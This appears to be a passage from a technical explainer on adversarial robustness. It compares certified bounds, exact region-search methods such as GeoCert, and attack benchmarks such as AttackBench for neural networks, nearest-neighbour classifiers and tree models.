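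The replacement makes the set of possible final outputs convex, so finding the worst case becomes a linear program. As with the 1-NN certificate, any feasible solution of the dual problem gives a valid bound. Wong and Kolter compute such a solution with a single backward pass through a slightly modified network, so they don't need to solve the linear program.

Their robust training minimises the worst-case loss that this calculation allows. The network therefore learns weights that both resist attacks and make the bound tight, which is why the gap between its two MNIST bounds is only 1.71 points. For the normally trained network, the certified distance for correctly labelled images was only about 0.007, far too small to certify robustness at a radius of 0.1.

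Carlini and colleagues noticed something similar with adversarial training, which doesn't use a certificate. Reluplex solved 81 of the 90 ℓ∞ cases for the adversarially trained network and 38 for the normal one. They suspected that the adversarially trained network might use its ReLU units more linearly. But the number of units that switched on or off between an image and its adversarial example did not differ significantly between the networks, so the cause remained unclear.

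This problem doesn't arise for 1-NN, because its lower and upper bounds are equal. For networks, a fair comparison has to track which bound it uses. The MNIST result holds because 1-NN's 27.06% is below the network's lower bound of 81.68%. If an attack had given a lower bound of only 20% and verification an upper bound of 100%, the comparison would have been inconclusive.

### Region search beyond k-NN

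The region-based attack also gives exact answers for single decision trees. If every split tests one feature, each leaf is a box, and we find the closest point in it by moving each feature only as far as the box requires.

A forest can have too many regions to search them all (about 10¹⁵ for ten trees with 32 leaves each), so Yang and colleagues searched only 100 per input, those around nearby training points. This worked less well than it had for 3-NN. It beat the black-box attack on five of the nine datasets, but on the Australian dataset its mean perturbation was 23% longer than the black-box attack's.

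*Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis, 2019) applies region search to ReLU networks. As long as no unit switches on or off, the network's scores are linear in the input. The inputs that share an on/off pattern therefore form a polyhedron, and crossing a facet normally switches exactly one unit. The paper's algorithm, GeoCert, searches outwards from the input, as GeoAdEx does.

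A k-NN label can change only at a facet between cells, while a network's label can also change inside a region, where two scores become equal. The points where they are equal form a flat boundary within the region, so GeoCert adds that boundary to the queue along with the facets.

Take a network with one input x and the score

s(x) = 1 + ReLU(x − 1) − 3 ReLU(x − 3),

where a positive score means class A and a negative score means class B. The score is 1 below x = 1, rises to 3 at x = 3 and then falls, reaching zero at 4.5. For an input at 0, GeoCert crosses the facets at 1 and 3, and then reaches the decision boundary at 4.5.

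A gradient attack on the same network succeeds only if it starts beyond 3. At x = 0 the gradient is zero. If random noise moves the starting point to 2, the gradient leads the attack back towards 1, because that lowers the score. This is the kind of local minimum that Carlini and colleagues found. Region search avoids it because it doesn't rely on the score getting steadily closer to zero.

A region in a ReLU network has at most one such facet per unit, far fewer than the k(n − k) candidate bisectors of an order-k cell. GeoCert also skips units that cannot switch on or off within the distance of a known adversarial example. It starts with a useful lower bound from an existing certificate, which is based on how quickly the network's output can change. Jordan and colleagues report that GeoCert gives tighter lower bounds than earlier methods when each runs for a moderate amount of time.

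The number of regions still limits the method. Even Carlini and colleagues' 72-unit network has 2⁷², or about 5 × 10²¹, possible patterns. GeoCert only visits regions closer than the decision boundary, but in high dimensions there can be a huge number of them. Jordan and colleagues acknowledge that its worst-case performance is poor.

Network size also limits other exact methods. In 2017, Carlini and colleagues put the limit at a few hundred units. Wong and Kolter's MNIST network has about 4,800, though it is small by other standards. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes Reluplex as slow and unsuitable for large networks, but cites later work that made exact search more efficient. Jordan and colleagues say that methods based on mixed-integer programming could handle reasonably small MNIST networks.

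### Estimating the minimum when nobody knows it

For larger networks, researchers have to judge attacks without knowing the optimum. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) ran 20 gradient attacks, in 102 implementations, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each image, they used the shortest successful perturbation from any run as their estimate of the minimum.

Some of the attacks are *minimum-norm*, which look for the shortest perturbation. Others are *fixed-budget*, which look for the most damaging perturbation within a given radius. To compare the two kinds, AttackBench plots the share of images that remain correctly labelled as the radius grows. A better attack makes this curve fall sooner, leaving less area under it.

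The score of an attack a on one network is

(ρε₀ − area under the curve of a) / (ρε₀ − area under the best curve),

where ρ is the network's ordinary accuracy and ε₀ is the radius at which the best curve reaches zero. An attack that always matches the best known perturbation scores 1, and one that never succeeds within ε₀ scores 0. AttackBench then averages the scores over several networks, so that an attack can't win by suiting just one.

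Suppose the best known distances for three correctly labelled images are 1, 2 and 3, so ε₀ is 3. An attack finds perturbations of length 1.1, 2.5 and 4. The area under its curve up to ε₀ is the mean of 1.1, 2.5 and 3, since the 4 is capped at ε₀. That area is 2.2, and the area for the best known distances is 2. The attack's score is (3 − 2.2)/(3 − 2) = 0.8.

If someone then finds a perturbation of length 1.5 for the third image, ε₀ drops to 2 and the same attack's score falls to 0.6. A score of 1 therefore means only that an attack equals the best known results. The true minimum may be smaller, since all the attacks may miss the same shorter perturbations.

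The 1-NN results show how large such a blind spot can be. Without the exact method, Yang and colleagues would have had only the straight-line, black-box and smoothed attacks to use on their nine datasets. The smallest mean distance from these three was 1.2 to 2.8 times the exact mean, depending on the dataset. Choosing the best attack for each input would have narrowed the gap somewhat. AttackBench's estimates are probably much closer to the optimum, because it uses many more attacks and neural networks have useful gradients, but we don't know how close without exact distances. One way to find out would be to run its attacks on networks small enough to solve exactly. Carlini and colleagues proposed in 2017 that others use their minimal examples to test new attacks this way.

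AttackBench also counts every forward and backward pass through the network and gives all attacks the same limit, because comparisons by number of steps favour attacks that do more work per step. Like the 2020 attack on k-NN, it keeps the shortest successful perturbation from the whole run, whereas many implementations return only the last one. Cinà and colleagues found five programming errors in existing attack code, and different implementations of the same attack gave significantly different results, so a weak result may come from the code rather than the method.

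More recent tests, such as Wang's 2026 evaluation of distance-based heads, don't always look for minimum-norm perturbations. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) focuses instead on the probability that a random perturbation leaves the label unchanged. It compares 229 networks and finds that adversarial training usually improved both this probability and resistance to attacks, often more than methods designed for random perturbations did.

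A high probability of surviving random noise is weak evidence that ε* is large. Suppose an MNIST image is 1.5 units from a flat decision boundary, which is about the mean distance for 1-NN. An attacker needs a perturbation just over 1.5 units long. A random perturbation twice that length is spread over 784 dimensions, so it typically moves the image only about 3/√784, or 0.11 units, towards or away from the boundary. To cross the boundary, it would have to move the image about 14 times that far towards it, which practically never happens.
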